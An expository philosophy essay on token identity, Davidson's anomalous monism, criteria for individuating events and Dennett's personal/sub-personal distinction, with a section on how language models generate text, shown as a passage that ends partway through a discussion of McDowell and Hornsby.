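# One Event, Two Descriptions: Token Identity, Personal and Sub-personal Explanation, and the Explanation of AI Systems

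## Background: events, descriptions and two ways of explaining what an agent does

A woman sees a friend across the street and raises her hand. One explanation is that she wanted to greet him. Another is that motor neurons fired and the muscles of her arm and shoulder contracted. Both are true, but they have very little in common. The first refers to a friend and a wish, while a physiologist with the right electrodes could work out the second without learning that there was a friend.

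An action and the bodily process involved in it may be two events, or one event that people can describe in either way. Philosophers use the term token identity for the view that each particular mental event or action is the same event as some particular physical event. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued for it in the essay "Mental Events" (1970). The view appeals to people who think that human beings are entirely physical, but also that "she wanted to greet him" is a good explanation which physiology will not replace.

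### Events, types and tokens

An event is something that happens at a time and a place, such as a smile, a wedding, an explosion or one particular raising of a hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) distinguishes events, such as explosions, which occur, from objects, such as stones, which exist. A stone is usually thought to be wholly present at every moment of its existence, while a wedding has parts spread over time, with the vows ending before the speeches start. Events also differ from facts. Caesar's death took place in Rome in 44 BCE, but the fact that he died holds in Lima today as much as it did in Rome then.

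The word "event" can mean a kind of happening or a single case of it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms "type" and "token" for this difference in 1906, using words as his example. A printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", each of which is a token of a single type, the English word "the". *Types and Tokens*, by Liebesman, gives the example of a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens. Likewise, raising a hand is a type of event, and the woman's raising of her hand on Tuesday morning is a token of that type. If she raises it again at the next corner, that is a second token of the same type.

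### One event, many descriptions

A description is a phrase that picks something out by its properties and relations. Since anything has a great many of those, many descriptions can pick out the same thing. For example, the tallest woman in the office may also be the treasurer of the chess club. Davidson thought that events are like people in this respect. Suppose someone comes home and flips a light switch, which illuminates the room and alerts a burglar. On his view, the flipping, the illuminating and the alerting are one event. *Anomalous Monism*, an entry written for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*, uses the example of the sinking of the Titanic, which can be the same event as the greatest maritime disaster even though being a sinking and being a disaster are different properties.

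In the hand example, "she raised her hand" and "her hand rose" report the same event, the first in mental vocabulary. For Davidson, an event is mental if some mental description is true of it and physical if some physical description is true of it, so one event can be both. A muscle twitch or a gust of wind could move her hand along the same path, but the mental description would then be false because she would not have done anything. The identity claim also covers events before the hand moved, so her deciding to wave is the same event as some firing of neurons in her brain.

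All this assumes a way of counting events. Suppose Brutus kills Caesar by stabbing him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* uses this case to ask whether the stabbing and the killing are two events or one. In 1969 Davidson proposed that x and y are the same event if and only if they have all the same causes and effects. By that test the stabbing is the killing, but when a metal ball rotates and heats up at the same time, the rotating and the heating are two events. In 1985 he replaced this test, proposing instead that events are the same if and only if they occupy the same region of space and time. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim counted events more finely. For him an event is an object's having a property at a time, and a different property makes a different event, so Caesar's death and Caesar's violent death can count as two. Davidson's sort of token identity needs the coarser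 way of counting, on which a single event can have both a mental property and a different, physical property.

### Materialism, in a stronger and a weaker form

Materialism is the thesis that everything is physical. Many philosophers now prefer the word "physicalism", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) treats the two as interchangeable. A materialist holds that the greeting given by the woman on the street required nothing non-physical. But "the mental is physical" can mean two things, depending on whether the claim is about types or tokens.

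*Type identity* is the claim that every mental property that anything has is identical to some physical property. The model is water and H2O. All water is H2O, and all H2O is water, because they are the same kind of stuff. Similarly, pain might turn out to be the firing of a certain sort of nerve fibre in every creature that is ever in pain.

*Token identity* is the claim that every particular mental event is identical to some physical event. It is weaker than type identity because it leaves open whether two wishes to greet a friend, one person's on Tuesday and another's on Friday, have anything physical in common that other states lack. Davidson claimed token identity only for beliefs, desires, intentions and other states whose content a "that"-clause can express, and set aside pains and tickles.

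Many materialists gave up type identity because of *multiple realisation*, the possibility, raised by Hilary Putnam in 1967, that one mental kind has different physical bases in different creatures. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain is a physical kind, all these animals must share a physical-chemical state that they are in when, and only when, they are in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false, given how much their nervous systems differ. He added that it seems at least possible for robots and Martians with no brain like ours to feel pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. If a mental kind goes with physical kind A in one animal and physical kind B in another, it cannot be identical to either. As the Stanford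 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that a materialist can accept this, because each pain can be a physical event without all pains being the same kind of physical event.

Token identity, the claim that every mental event is a physical event, does not imply that an event's physical properties settle its mental ones. It allows two events to be exact physical copies of each other even if only one of them is a decision to wave. Davidson ruled this out by adding supervenience, the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the idea with a dot-matrix image. The image may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point of a grid, so two such images cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots.

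Supervenience is a real restriction, because some properties fail to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's shapes and colours, but it is not by El Greco, so being by El Greco does not supervene on the make-up of the canvas. The restriction runs in one direction only, so physically different events may be mentally alike, as multiple realisation requires. Some philosophers take the "cannot" in supervenience to mean that the laws of nature forbid a mental difference without a physical one, and others that no possible world of any kind contains one.

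### Causing and explaining

Even if only one thing happened when the hand went up, there can be two answers to the question of why it did. Davidson accounts for this by distinguishing causation from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates the distinction with a bomb whose explosion brings down a bridge. If the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, then it is true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse. But this is useless as an explanation, because an inspector who heard only this would still not know why the bridge fell.

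Causation holds between events however we describe them, so a true causal statement stays true if we replace one description of the cause with another description of the same event. Philosophers call such a relation *extensional*. Explanation is *intensional*, meaning that the same replacement can make an explanation fail, because an explanation has to make the outcome intelligible and only some descriptions of the cause do that.

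If token identity is right, the woman's decision to wave was a neural event, n. In that case, "Her decision made her hand go up" and "n made her hand go up" describe the same cause and effect, but they explain different things. A description of n would not help her friend work out whether she was waving at him or at the bus. Nor could a doctor use her wish to greet someone to explain why her left arm moves more slowly than her right. The event being explained is also described in a particular way, so "Why did she greet him?" and "Why did her hand rise?" can be questions about one event and still need different answers.

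A *personal-level* explanation accounts for what a whole agent does in terms of what the agent believes, wants, feels or intends. A *sub-personal* explanation accounts for behaviour in terms of the states and workings of the agent's parts. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969. One sub-personal explanation, given as an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that the early visual system judges depth from the disparity between the two retinal images.

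### How a language model produces text

People now explain what machines do in the same two ways. When someone types a greeting to a chatbot and it replies "Hello", a user may think it was returning the greeting, while an engineer may point to a calculation that made "Hello" the most probable way to begin. Understanding the engineer's answer requires some knowledge of how these systems work.

A *language model* is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. It first cuts the text into *text tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A short common word is usually one text token, while a long rare one may be three or four. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of text tokens. Its main component is a *neural network*, a long series of fairly simple arithmetical operations arranged in layers, each working on the previous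 layer's output. Each text token enters the network as a list of numbers, and the layers transform these lists using information from elsewhere in the text.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, for instance by multiplying it. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the model's predictions improve. Further rounds of training push the model towards the kind of answers its developers want. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input, and a different input gives different activations. The weights are thus more like a standing object, while the activations are part of an event.

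What happens is a pass through the network, from the input to the last layer. At the end of it there is a score for every text token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of text token i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which makes every probability positive and makes them all add up to 1. A text token whose score is one point higher than another's comes out about 2.7 times as probable. After "She raised her hand to", a model might give "wave" a probability of 0.3 and "greet" 0.1, with a sliver for almost everything else (the figures are only for illustration).

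So far the network has produced only a list of probabilities for the next text token. A further step, *sampling*, draws one text token at random according to these probabilities, though an operator can set the program to always take the most probable one. The program adds the chosen text token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of two hundred text tokens takes two hundred passes. Because the draw is random, the same weights and the same question can produce different replies.

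The network has thousands of activations at any one point in a pass, and a single activation usually has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations that occur when the text concerns something recognisable, such as a particular city or the French language. They call such a pattern a *feature* and often treat it as a direction. If **a** is the list of activations and **d** is the list of numbers that defines the direction, the product **a · d** measures how strongly the feature is present.

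The word "token" has one sense in philosophy and another in computing. In "token event" and "token identity" it means a single dated occurrence. A text token is a unit of text, and token identity is not a thesis about text tokens. Both uses go back to Peirce, whose own example was words on a page, but they now conflict. For example, the entry "the" in a model's vocabulary is a text token, but in Peirce's terms it is a type.

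## The argument that an action and a brain event are one event

### One action, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house run a murderous state, and the man knows that the water will kill them. As he works, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract and relax, and his nerve fibres produce substances that physiologists study. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks rhythmically.

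In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm, operates a pump, replenishes a household's water supply and poisons the household. She concludes that this is one action with four descriptions. Moving his arm is operating the pump because his hand is on the handle. Operating the pump is replenishing the supply because of where the pipe leads, and replenishing the supply is poisoning the household because the water contains poison. Each description takes in more of the surroundings, but the man makes no extra movement.

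Anscombe would find out whether the man is doing something intentionally by asking him why he is doing it. He can give a reason for pumping, but if asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he may reply that he hadn't noticed, in which case he is not doing it intentionally. The same action can thus be intentional under one description but not another.

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers going back to 1963, applies this to the case of the light switch and the burglar. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the burglar, though for Davidson the flipping and the alerting are one event. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby prefers to say that someone who flips a switch and turns on a light has done two things, but only one action took place.

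### Reasons as causes

In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that a reason could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the usual view at the time, this sentence made the kneeling intelligible without naming a cause of it. According to Lepore and Ludwig, Davidson came to doubt this view while supervising a student, Dan Bennett, who had spent a year in England with Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire. These doubts led to Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

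In that paper, a reason is a pair of attitudes. The agent has some "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions with a certain property, and believes that this action, under some description, has that property. The woman in the street wants to greet her friend and believes that raising her hand is a way of greeting him. Anyone who knows this can understand why raising her hand appealed to her.

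But people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has three reasons to move his hand: to swat a fly, to relieve a cramp and to wave. He may want to do all three and still have moved it only because he wanted to swat the fly. Each desire would make the movement reasonable, so reasonableness cannot be what distinguishes the desire he acted on. Davidson answered that the man acted on the desire that caused the movement.

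This argument is more a challenge than a proof. Davidson claimed only that the causal reading was the best account of "because" in the absence of a satisfactory alternative, which philosophers such as Georg Henrik von Wright and Carl Ginet have since tried to provide. But he had good answers to the standard objections. One objection was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, while wanting to turn on a light and turning it on are linked in meaning. Davidson replied that links in meaning hold between descriptions of events. For example, if A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

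Another objection was that causes require laws, and nobody knows a law that connects wanting light to flipping switches. Davidson pointed out that he could see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. In his view, a causal claim implies that some law exists, but the speaker doesn't have to know what it is.

A reason can cause a person's movement without the person acting for that reason. In a 1973 essay, Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. The desire and belief have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

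The 1963 argument also does not establish token identity. If it works, it establishes that reasons cause actions, but a dualist can agree that the woman's decision caused her greeting and still deny that the greeting was a physical event.

### From causes to token identity

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, the 1970 essay, began with three claims that seem to contradict one another:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes. If someone sank the battleship Bismarck, for example, his perceptions and decisions caused a movement of his body, which caused the ship to sink.
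- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
- No strict law allows anyone to predict or explain mental events.

Davidson held that laws, like explanations, depend on how we describe events, while causation does not. So a decision can cause a hand to rise, and a strict law can cover the two events, without there being a strict law about decisions. In the 1963 paper he imagined that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be silly to look for a law relating events reported on those pages. He thought it only slightly less silly to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes, since a precise law would use other concepts.

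The argument for identity is then short. Let *m* be the woman's decision to wave and *p* the rising of her hand.

1. *m* caused *p*.
2. So there is a strict law that covers *m* and *p* under some pair of descriptions.
3. No strict law contains mental terms, so the law must cover *m* under a description that is not mental.
4. Only physics has strict laws, so this description of *m* is physical.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event. So *m* is a physical event.

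The law has the form P₁ → P₂, where P₁ is a physical kind to which *m* also belongs, and not the form M → P, where M stands for decisions to wave. The same reasoning applies when a physical event causes a mental one, as when the sight of the friend causes the woman to believe that he is there. Davidson called the position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because it holds that all events are physical, and anomalous because it holds that mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws.

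A strict law has no exceptions and needs no clause such as "other things being equal". The entry in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* adds that the law must belong to a theory whose laws govern every event in its domain and whose events have no causes outside that domain. "All men are mortal" has no exceptions, but it is not strict in Davidson's sense because it does not belong to such a theory. A strict law can be probabilistic, provided it includes everything that affects the outcome.

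The claim that every cause and effect fall under such a law is probably the easiest to doubt. Davidson assumed it without argument in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* sets out his later defence, which depends on what counts as a change. Suppose that "grue" means green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. An emerald that stays green goes from grue to bleen without changing. Davidson argued that real changes are those we describe with predicates that can appear in laws.

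That may be so, but laws with exceptions would distinguish real changes from false ones just as well. Anscombe argued in 1971 that people can know that one thing caused another without believing any generalisation. Davidson can reply that a law may exist in terms those people have never heard of, but this shows only that strict laws are possible. Anyone who does not assume strict laws can stop at step 2.

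### Why mental terms might not fit into strict laws

Strict laws that mention only mental events are easy to rule out, because too much from outside the mind affects what happens in it. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday and that the library is closed on Tuesdays will usually believe that the library is closed, but not if a blow to the head intervenes.

The harder case is a mixed law, which links mental events to physical ones. Davidson hinted at why there might be none by considering how to define, without mental terms, a man's believing that there is life on Mars. The definition might be that he makes the sound "Yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But the sound shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, made the sound intentionally and meant it as an answer. Every repair to the definition adds another mental condition. What a belief makes someone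 do depends on his other beliefs and desires, and the list of these seems endless.

Davidson's main argument concerns rationality. Nobody could assign lengths to objects if *a* could be longer than *b* and *b* longer than *c* without *a* being longer than *c*. This transitivity is part of what makes a measurement a measurement of length. Davidson thought that coherence plays a similar part in describing minds. We can accuse a person of a mistake or an inconsistency only if most of their beliefs are coherent, and someone whose attitudes made no sense at all would have no attitudes. An interpreter must therefore be ready to revise the beliefs she attributes to a person as she learns more about his behaviour. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard, since an electron's charge need not be reasonable given its position. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect two sets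 of descriptions governed by such different standards.

He admitted that this was not a proof, and there are gaps in it. Length also depends on a whole system of measurements, and yet length has a place in physics. Kim tried to tighten the argument by claiming that mixed laws would force physical standards on the mental and so put its rationality at risk. His critics replied that physical laws might happen to produce rational patterns anyway. (A pocket calculator's circuits obey no arithmetical rule as such, but its answers are right.)

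Supervenience raises a further difficulty because it implies that any event physically just like the woman's decision is also a decision to wave, which looks very much like a strict mixed law. Davidson's best reply was that supervenience holds only when other things are equal. This saves his view from contradiction but weakens the tie between mind and body that supervenience was meant to provide.

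### What the argument needs from science

Earlier identity theorists expected experiments to support their view. If researchers found that a certain brain process always accompanied a certain sensation, they could conclude that the two were one. Charles Taylor wrote that unless a given mental event is invariably accompanied by a given brain process, there is no ground for even raising the question of identity. Davidson thought this confused types with tokens. The woman's decision on Tuesday morning happens only once, so nothing can "invariably" accompany it. Only a kind of event can recur, and Davidson's argument does not link kinds of mental event to kinds of brain event.

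The argument does not mention neurons either. If its premises are true, we can know that the woman's decision is some physical event without knowing which one. Someone who knew the complete physical history of the universe might still be unable to explain even a single decision as a decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares Davidson's argument with one David Lewis gave in 1966. Lewis defined each kind of mental state by its typical causes and effects, added that physics can explain every physical effect that has an explanation, and concluded that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state (type identity). Davidson's argument, by contrast, works only if no strict laws connect mental and physical kinds.

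Step 3 shows that the decision has a description that is not mental, but this description could in principle be biological, or belong to some science of the immaterial. To conclude that the description must be physical, Davidson relied on the idea that physics is a closed system, in which every physical event has a physical explanation. This thesis is called the *causal closure of the physical*.

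Closure is an awkward assumption for an argument against dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the rising of the hand already has a physical explanation, then the decision that caused it is either physical or a second cause in addition to a physical one. The only dualists left to refute are those who accept such double causes. Descartes did not accept them, since he held that the mind causes some bodily movements that have no sufficient physical cause. Against him, closure assumes much of what Davidson wanted to prove. Closure also does not follow from Davidson's other premises, which leave open whether events that are biological but not physical might have physical effects.

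A materialist can defend closure by pointing out that physiologists who trace muscle contractions back through the nerves keep finding physical causes. This defence seems good, but it makes the argument for token identity depend on scientific evidence, though not on any particular correlation between brain states and decisions. Closure also raises the question of whether the woman's reasons contribute anything to her action if it has a physical cause.

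### How large is the physical event?

Davidson originally claimed that every mental event that interacts with the physical world has a physical description true of it alone. It is natural to imagine a description of some neurons over a few hundred milliseconds, but Davidson gave up that picture in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that a strict law would relate the distribution of forces and matter at one time, across a region much larger than the agent, to the distribution at a later time.

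A law without exceptions has to include everything that could interfere between the cause and the effect. Suppose the woman's hand rises half a second after her decision. Light travels about 150,000 kilometres in that time, so the law would have to describe everything within that distance of her hand.

After this change, Davidson claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". This is a weak claim, because a thought that 2 + 2 = 4 occurs in the Milky Way, and "occurs in the Milky Way" is a physical description. The change is also hard to reconcile with his own 1985 criterion, which identifies events by their region of space and time. A decision is not 300,000 kilometres across, so it cannot be what the law describes. If the decision is only part of what the law describes, we need some other reason to call that part physical, because the law does not single it out.

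The philosopher Michael Antony raised a related objection in 2003. Imagine an event made up of a neural event and the accompanying thinking of an immaterial mind. The combination has a physical description, so it is physical by Davidson's test, even though materialists deny that the immaterial half exists. One reply is that such a combination is no more a real event than this morning's rain together with a distant supernova. Another is that if every physical event has a physical explanation, the immaterial half would have no effects, and nobody could have evidence for it. The second reply works for people who already accept closure, but not for anyone who needed an argument against dualism. What remains of Davidson's materialism has to rest mostly on closure and supervenience, and he never explained how supervenience would work with physical events of this size.

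### Counting by causes, by regions and by properties

Step 5 takes for granted that one event can have both a mental and a physical description. On Kim's finer way of counting events this is much harder to arrange. With [*x*, *P*, *t*] standing for object *x*'s having property *P* at time *t*, his rule is

$$[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t'] \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x = y,\; P = Q \text{ and } t = t'$$

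On Kim's criterion, the woman's decision is her having the property of deciding to wave, and the neural event is her having the property of being in a particular neural state. These are one event only if the two properties are the same, in which case everyone who decides to wave is in that neural state. Token identity therefore implies type identity, and multiple realisation counts against both. Davidson saw this in 1970 and took it as a reason to reject the criterion.

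He had an independent argument for his own kind of events, which came from grammar. "Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna at 2 a.m." implies that Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna. To explain why, Davidson treated the sentence as saying that there was an event with several properties:

$$\exists e\,[\text{Strolled}(\text{Sebastian}, e) \wedge \text{In}(e, \text{Bologna}) \wedge \text{At}(e, \text{2 a.m.})]$$

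If we drop the last condition, the remaining sentence must still be true. On this analysis there was one stroll, and the adverbs describe it. Kim's theory risks implying that Sebastian took three strolls at once: a stroll, a stroll in Bologna and a stroll at 2 a.m. Kim replied that the property that constitutes an event differs from the properties the event has. On his view, strolling constitutes Sebastian's stroll, and being at 2 a.m. is a property the stroll has.

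Davidson agreed that grammar does not decide harder cases, such as whether a poisoning is a killing. But the identity theorist can use Kim's reply. Perhaps a neural property makes up the event in the woman's head, and being a decision is only true of that event, as being at 2 a.m. is true of the stroll. To rule this out, Kim would have to show that being a decision is the sort of property that makes up an event of its own.

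Davidson's two criteria also have problems. Quine objected that the 1969 test, by causes and effects, is circular, and Davidson agreed. Causes are themselves events, so to find out whether the decision and the neural event have the same causes, we must already be able to tell whether events are identical. His 1985 test, by regions of space and time, avoids the circularity but counts the metal ball's rotating and its heating as one event. It also makes token identity very easy to establish. If the decision and the firing happen in exactly the same place at the same time, they are one event by definition, and the argument from strict laws is unnecessary. A dualist who thought that decisions were non-physical events in the brain would be unlikely to accept this as a refutation.

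De Pinedo (2006), in *Anomalous Monism: Oscillating between Dogmas*, tests the identity claim on beliefs. A man learns that Raymond Chandler wrote seven novels, and so also comes to believe that Chandler wrote more than one. If acquiring each belief was the same physical event, then acquiring one was the same event as acquiring the other, even though the two beliefs can explain different actions. Davidson can accept this, because explanations depend on how an event is described, but the event is the same under any description.

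De Pinedo's deeper worry is that nothing could ever show that a mental and a physical description pick out the same event, so the identity must be taken on faith. The reply is that the derivation gives a reason to think each decision has a physical description, even if nobody can match the mental description to the physical one. The strength of this reply depends on whether causes require strict laws, and De Pinedo denies that they do.

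### Where and when an action happens

If an action is a brain event, it should happen where and when the brain event does. Suppose the people in the house in Anscombe's example die three weeks after the man finishes pumping. Davidson held that the killing was the pumping, which seems to imply that the man killed them three weeks before they died.

The best answer is that we can describe an event by what happened later. "The birth of the future president" can describe something that happened fifty years before the election, and "killing" can describe the pumping because the pumping later caused a death. The man had finished acting when he let go of the handle, although nobody could truly call it a killing until someone had died. This sounds odd, but it is less odd than supposing that he went on acting for three weeks. Davidson later changed his view of when such an action takes place, but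 he still held that the pumping and the killing were one event.

Hornsby (1981) and Drew Leder (1985) thought the difficulty went beyond timing. Suppose a woman repays a debt by bank transfer. The repaying involves her, two banks and the law of contract, and it seems absurd to ask for its position to the nearest millimetre. If a neural event has a precise location and the repaying does not, it is hard to see how they can be the same event.

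The answer about killing also helps here. Her repaying the debt can be the same event as her pressing a button, which counts as a repayment because of the banks and the contract. The pressing has a location, even if nobody would ordinarily ask where it happened.

That leaves the boundary inside the body. A chain of neural events leads up to the movement of her finger, and Hornsby asked which part of it is the action and which parts are its causes or effects. Neuroscientists don't consider debts when they classify events, so there is no particular reason to expect one of their events to begin and end where the action does. There may be many overlapping candidates, with no reason to choose one over the others.

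An identity theorist can say that ordinary things have vague edges too. Nobody knows exactly where Mont Blanc stops, but every candidate for the mountain consists of rock and ice, and no one concludes that the mountain is something more than rock and ice. Similarly, if every candidate for the pressing is a physical event, the vagueness does not help the dualist. But it is a problem for Davidson's initial claim that exactly one physical event is the action.

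Leder also argued that only correlations between types could give us evidence for a particular identity, because we would need to compare many cases to tell an identity from a coincidence. Leder may well be right about how we would find out which neural event a decision was. But Davidson argued that there is such an event, and his argument does not depend on our finding it.

Hornsby, Leder and the philosopher John McDowell drew a more modest conclusion. They held that although a person consists entirely of matter, it does not follow that everything a person does is an event that physics could describe. On their view, events are not made of matter, so a materialist need not claim that they are all physical. This avoids all the problems about location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it revives the question Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in the 1640s, of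 how something with no precise location can cause something that has one.

### Kripke's argument and constitution

The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, argued that if two names refer to the same thing, then what they name could not have been two different things. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so Hesperus could not have existed without Phosphorus. This identity is necessary even though astronomers had to discover it.

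Let A be a particular pain and B the brain event that accompanies it. If A is B, B could not have occurred without A. But it seems possible for B to have occurred while the subject felt nothing. If that is possible, A and B are two events.

Materialists often say that such possibilities are illusions. It also seems possible that heat could have been something other than the motion of molecules. Kripke agreed that the heat case is an illusion. He said that people who imagine heat without moving molecules are imagining something else that feels hot. He thought that no similar explanation would work for pain, because anything that feels just like pain is pain.

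Davidson's identity claim does not cover pains, and he has an answer for decisions. In his view, an event is mental only under a description, and a description can be true of an event without having to be true of it. The storm that delayed the wedding would still have been the same storm if nobody had been getting married. In the same way, the neural event in the woman's head might have occurred without being a decision to wave. Davidson therefore has to say that her decision could have occurred without being a decision, which many people will find hard to believe.

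Colin McGinn (1977) suggested a reply that works for pains as well. When people seem to imagine A without B, they may be imagining a different pain, just like A, that is not an event of B's physical kind, which token identity allows. They may also be imagining an event physically just like B that is not a pain. Davidson could allow this too, because he came to hold that supervenience applies only within the actual world. A materialist who wants physical facts to settle mental facts in every possible world cannot use the second half.

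Another response is to give up identity but keep materialism. Richard Boyd argued in 1980 that materialists need to claim only that mental events are physical in their composition. Derk Pereboom developed the idea, first with Hilary Kornblith in 1991. A statue and the lump of clay that constitutes it are in the same place, but they seem to be two things, because squashing would destroy the statue and leave the clay. Pereboom thinks that mental events are related to brain events in the same way. The woman could have made that very decision even if a few different neurons had been involved, just as a ship could have had one different plank, but the firing of exactly those neurons could not have happened without them. By Kripke's principle, the decision and the firing are then two events, and the firing constitutes the decision.

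A defender of identity can question the example. We have fairly firm opinions about which changes a ship would survive, but it is much less clear that, with other neurons at work, the woman would have made the *same* decision and not another one just like it. Some philosophers also think that what a thing could have been depends on how we describe it. Whether we call an object a statue or clay affects which changes we think it can survive, but the statue and the clay may still be one thing. Davidson's 1985 criterion would settle the matter, since it rules out two events in the same region, but anyone who believes in constitution will reject it for that reason.

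Constitution needs no strict laws, and it fits easily with multiple realisation, because different physical events can constitute decisions of the same kind. But it implies that there are two events in the woman's head, where Davidson counted one, and both seem to cause her hand to go up.

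## Explaining a person and explaining the parts of a person

Identity and constitution are rival answers to how many events there were when the woman raised her hand. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett began instead with the ways people explain what someone does, using pain as his main example.

### Where an explanation of pain stops

Suppose a man puts his hand on a hot stove and snatches it away. If we ask him why, he says that it hurt, and if we ask where, he points to his palm. But if we ask how he can tell that the pain is in his palm and not in his elbow, he has no answer, because he did not work it out from anything. Dennett thought that personal explanations of pain stop once we have said that someone is in pain, that he knows which part of him hurts and that this made him react.

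A physiologist can add much detail about receptors in the skin, signals to the spinal cord and the motor neurons that bend the arm. But Dennett held that she has then changed the subject from the man's pain to his nervous system. Hornsby (2000) explains in *Personal and Sub-Personal* that part of Dennett's reason was that pain compels. The man felt that he had to pull his hand away. This compulsion is different from the necessity with which a muscle contracts when its nerve fires, and the physiologist's account includes only the latter.

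Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein had already argued that explanations can stop early, and that people mistake some questions about persons for questions about inner machinery. Hornsby suggests that if someone asked them how a healthy woman moves her hand when she wants to, they would answer "She just can".

Dennett also concluded that it makes no sense to identify pains and beliefs with brain states, because pains and beliefs belong only in explanations that are not mechanistic. This did not make him a dualist, because he thought that words such as "pain" do not refer to things. Similarly, a man can do something for his daughter's sake, but her sake is not a thing that could be either physical or non-physical.

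### Little people in the head

Around 1960, psychologists such as J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave began to describe parts of people in psychological terms. "The visual system judges depth" is one such description. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, sets out two objections to describing parts of people this way.

One objection is that it commits the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of applying a word to a part when it is true only of the whole. Water is wet, but its hydrogen atoms are not. Wittgenstein wrote that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker concluded in 2003 that applying psychological words to a brain makes no sense.

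Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness justifies stretching the words. Wittgenstein's own remark permits this, since it includes things that behave like human beings. The reply shows that such descriptions need not be nonsense, but how much they tell us depends on the case. For example, when neuroscientists say that certain cells "prefer" vertical lines, they mean that the cells fire most when a vertical line appears, which has little in common with a person preferring tea to coffee.

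The other objection is that such descriptions commit the *homunculus fallacy* (a homunculus is a little man). If a woman recognises her friend because something in her head looks at an image and recognises him, we still have to explain how that thing recognises him. Adding another little man inside the first would only postpone the problem.

Attneave pointed out in 1961 that the regress does not arise if a team of less intelligent homunculi replaces the single intelligent one. A driver who hears "second left, then right at the church" has to keep the directions in working memory. In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided working memory into three components. A "phonological loop" holds speech-like sounds, a "visuo-spatial sketchpad" holds images and positions, and a "central executive" coordinates the other two and picks out what is relevant.

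Psychologists can divide the loop again, into a store and a process of rehearsal. The store only has to hold a trace of a sound for a moment, and rehearsal only has to renew the trace before it fades. Neither task requires knowing what a church is. Further divisions should end in components so simple that a biologist can describe them without psychological words.

This works only if the components do get simpler. The central executive is the weak point in the example, because deciding what is relevant is much of what made the driver's task intelligent. An explanation that stops there still leaves a homunculus to explain. Hornsby adds that "less clever" can mislead, because parts of the visual system carry out in microseconds tasks that would take a person years without a computer. The calculations can be very hard, as long as the component doesn't have to understand them.

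Drayson presents Dennett's 1969 distinction as a defence of homunculi, but Dänzer points out in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) that Dennett's 1969 book firmly rejected them. At that time Dennett accepted only that events in the nervous system could have content, that is, be about something. By 1978 he had come to accept homunculi.

### Reasons, subsystems and isolated information

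Hornsby and John McDowell thought the early distinction was between two quite different kinds of understanding. McDowell agreed with Davidson that standards of rationality govern explanations by beliefs and desires. Such an explanation makes an action intelligible by showing that it is more or less what the agent rationally ought to do, which physiological explanations don't do. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, connects this reading with Wilfrid Sellars's separation of a "space of reasons" from a "space of causes".

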